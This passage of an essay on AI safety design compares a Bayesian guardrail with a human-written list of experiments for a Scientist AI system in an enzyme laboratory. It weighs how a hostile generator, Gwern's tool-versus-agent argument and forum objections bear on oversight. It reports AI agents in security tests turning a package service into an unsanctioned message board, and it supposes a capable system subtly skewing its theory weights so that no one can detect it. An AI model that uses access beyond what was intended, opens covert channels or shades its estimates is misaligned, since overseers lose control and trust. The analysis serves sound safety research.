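Suppose the enzyme laboratory keeps the world model and the inference machine but replaces the generator with a biologist's list of 20 experiments. It then no longer needs the estimator or the GFlowNet. If the world model supplies 100 theories and each experiment has two possible results, the program needs only 2,000 probabilities to score the list, and people can check any of them.

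The table shows how this changes the main risks.

| Risk | Generator with a guardrail | Human-written list |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful protocol that nobody has considered | Remains if the guardrail misses it | Falls to almost nothing if each entry is specific |
| An experiment that tampers with its own records | Depends on the instruction to exclude tampering | Falls, unless an entry gives access to the records |
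| A hazard that the biologist overlooked in an ordinary experiment | The guardrail may catch it | Remains, unless the laboratory keeps the guardrail |
| Safe experiments that are dangerous in sequence | Remains | Remains |
| A user who asks the inference machine for dangerous knowledge | Remains if the guardrail misses it | Unchanged |
| Wrong theories that mislead the scientist | Remains | Remains, and the list may contain no experiment that would expose them |

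The list restricts only one of the system's outputs, since people still read the theories that the world model writes. If it suggests that a contaminating microbe is destroying the protein, the biologist may well add an experiment to look for that microbe. This is good science, but it also gives the system some influence over the next list. A laboratory that wanted the full protection of a low-bandwidth oracle would have to hide the theories as well, and would lose much of the benefit of the world model.

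How much the list limits the system depends on which experiments would test its theories. Suppose one of the world model's theories is that the enzyme works in living cells but stops working when the laboratory breaks them open. If all 20 experiments begin by breaking the cells open, none can test this theory directly. Someone has to add an experiment that can, and that person may not know of one.

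A system restricted to a fixed list could not design a new procedure for a new theory, or combine familiar parts in an unexpected way as Melvin did with its two crystals. When the set of questions is settled, such as which of 20 standard tests to run next, a fixed list could have almost no disadvantage.

### Permitting some experiments or blocking others

Unlike a list of permitted experiments, a guardrail allows experiments that people did not write down, unless it classifies them as harmful. This difference matters most for experiments that nobody has thought of.

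A good Bayesian guardrail would be cautious about many of these. Suppose theories with a tenth of the total weight predict that a new mixture will explode. The guardrail should put the risk at at least 10 percent, even though the leading theory predicts no explosion. Bengio and colleagues see this averaging as an advantage over systems that settle on a single explanation and become overconfident. But a reaction that no theory predicts adds nothing to the estimate, whereas a list would exclude the mixture even if nobody knew why it was dangerous.

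Avoiding dangerous experiments can also mean losing information. If two theories are equally likely and only one predicts an explosion, mixing the chemicals would yield one bit of information, with a 50 percent chance of an explosion. The disagreement between the theories makes the experiment both informative and dangerous. A guardrail should block it, and a capable generator might then find a safer test of the same question, such as mixing a tiny amount behind a shield. A system limited to a fixed list could choose that safer test only if someone had included it.

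How well blocking works depends heavily on how often the generator writes harmful proposals. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is harmful and the guardrail catches 90 percent of harmful proposals. Over 50 rounds, the chance of running a harmful experiment is 0.5 percent. A list of 20 with the same rate of harmful entries, checked equally well, has a risk of 0.2 percent, which is not much lower. But if the generator were hostile and wrote a harmful protocol every time, the guardrail would have to catch 99.96 percent of them to keep the risk over 50 rounds to 2 percent. The list's risk would stay at 0.2 percent even with a hostile chooser, as long as the harm comes from single entries.

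Permissions can fail too if they are broad. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe security tests at OpenAI in which AI agents were allowed to use a service for installing software packages. The agents turned it into a message board, which nobody had meant to permit, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. An entry such as "use the robot arm" would also permit uses that nobody intended.

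Lu and Bengio recommend using both methods. People set the boundaries of what a system may do and decide which harms are unacceptable and how much risk to tolerate. Before an important action, control software can use predictions from a system such as Scientist AI, along with other checks, to decide whether to allow the action, ask for a new plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safe alternative. In a laboratory, people could permit certain chemicals, quantities and instruments, let a generator compose protocols from them, and use the guardrail to look for dangerous combinations. This leaves more room for discovery than a list of finished experiments. But the permitted parts can still interact in ways that the people who chose them did not foresee, so safety depends more on the guardrail.

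### Whether choosing data requires an agent

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems confined to giving information will lose out to systems that act. Part of the argument is economic. If a person's decisions take up half the time in a process, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the whole process, so competitors will be tempted to remove the person.

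Agents also learn better, because the abilities that let a system choose actions let it choose what to learn from. A model learns little from most data points but may learn a great deal from one in an unexplored region. Data from human experts also have large gaps, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and so never record their consequences. The chemists who kept to pH 8 left similar but less severe gaps.

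Choosing experiments instead of drawing them at random can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a reaction works below some temperature and fails above it, and a laboratory wants to locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the range. This takes on the order of 1,000 tests at random temperatures, but only ten if the program always tests the middle of the remaining range. Gwern cites similar theoretical results, in which the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε).

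This argument is strong against a system that learns only from whatever data it receives, but weaker against Scientist AI, which chooses experiments for their information gain. It is also weaker against a human-written list than it first appears, because a program choosing from a list of 1,000 evenly spaced temperatures can find the boundary in the same ten tests. The program loses this advantage only when the list lacks the useful experiments, for example when the boundary depends on pressure and every entry uses the same pressure.

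Gwern also points out that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough data the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. That may be true of performance, but the agent's extra actions could still be unsafe.

The economic pressure to remove human approval depends on how long experiments take. If a yeast culture grows for 20 hours and a person spends one hour approving the next experiment, removing the approval step speeds up the work by 5 percent. If the experiment is a one-minute computer program, the same change makes the work 61 times as fast. A laboratory that grows cells can therefore keep human approval with little delay, while a group that studies software would be slowed much more.

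Consequence-invariant training also adds a delay, because new results enter the predictor's data only in a later training run. A laboratory could avoid the wait by including each result in the next question. But Bengio and colleagues warn that feeding a system's outputs and new observations back into its questions can turn it into an agent, and the research cycle comes close to doing this. The safest version of the cycle would retrain the system between rounds, which may be affordable for a small specialised model but not for a very large one. Gwern's argument is strong here, because a rival without this restriction could learn from each result immediately.

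### Whether a prediction is an action under another name

When Bengio and colleagues presented the proposal on an online forum, one commenter objected that it distinguishes too sharply between agents and other systems. A program that rates chess moves looks like a classifier, but if someone plays the move it rates highest, the same program plays chess. The commenter argued that the only change is that people now call its output a move. Similarly, an estimate of information gain becomes a choice of experiment when a robot runs the highest-scoring protocol.

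The objection is right about the complete system, and the 2026 paper acknowledges that a scaffold can make the whole system agentic. The objection is less convincing about the predictor. In the same discussion, another participant replied that a dangerous agent is more likely to emerge when training rewards real-world outcomes, measures them over long periods and connects the system closely to the world. A model that learns from fixed data is at the low-risk end of that range. For example, two systems may give a chess move the same rating, but only the one trained to win could have been rewarded for misleading its opponent.

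The commenter also doubted that the design leaves only one correct answer to each question. Several world models might fit the data equally well, and a very capable system could pick whichever gave the answers it preferred. In theory, Bayesian averaging prevents this by including every model at its proper weight, but a real network only approximates those weights. If two theories about the enzyme should each have a weight of 0.5 and the network gives them 0.6 and 0.4, nobody may be able to tell whether the error is deliberate. Such an error can only change the order in which the laboratory runs a fixed list of 20 experiments, but when the system generates the experiments, the error can also change which ones are proposed. The guardrail may miss this because it relies on the same weights.
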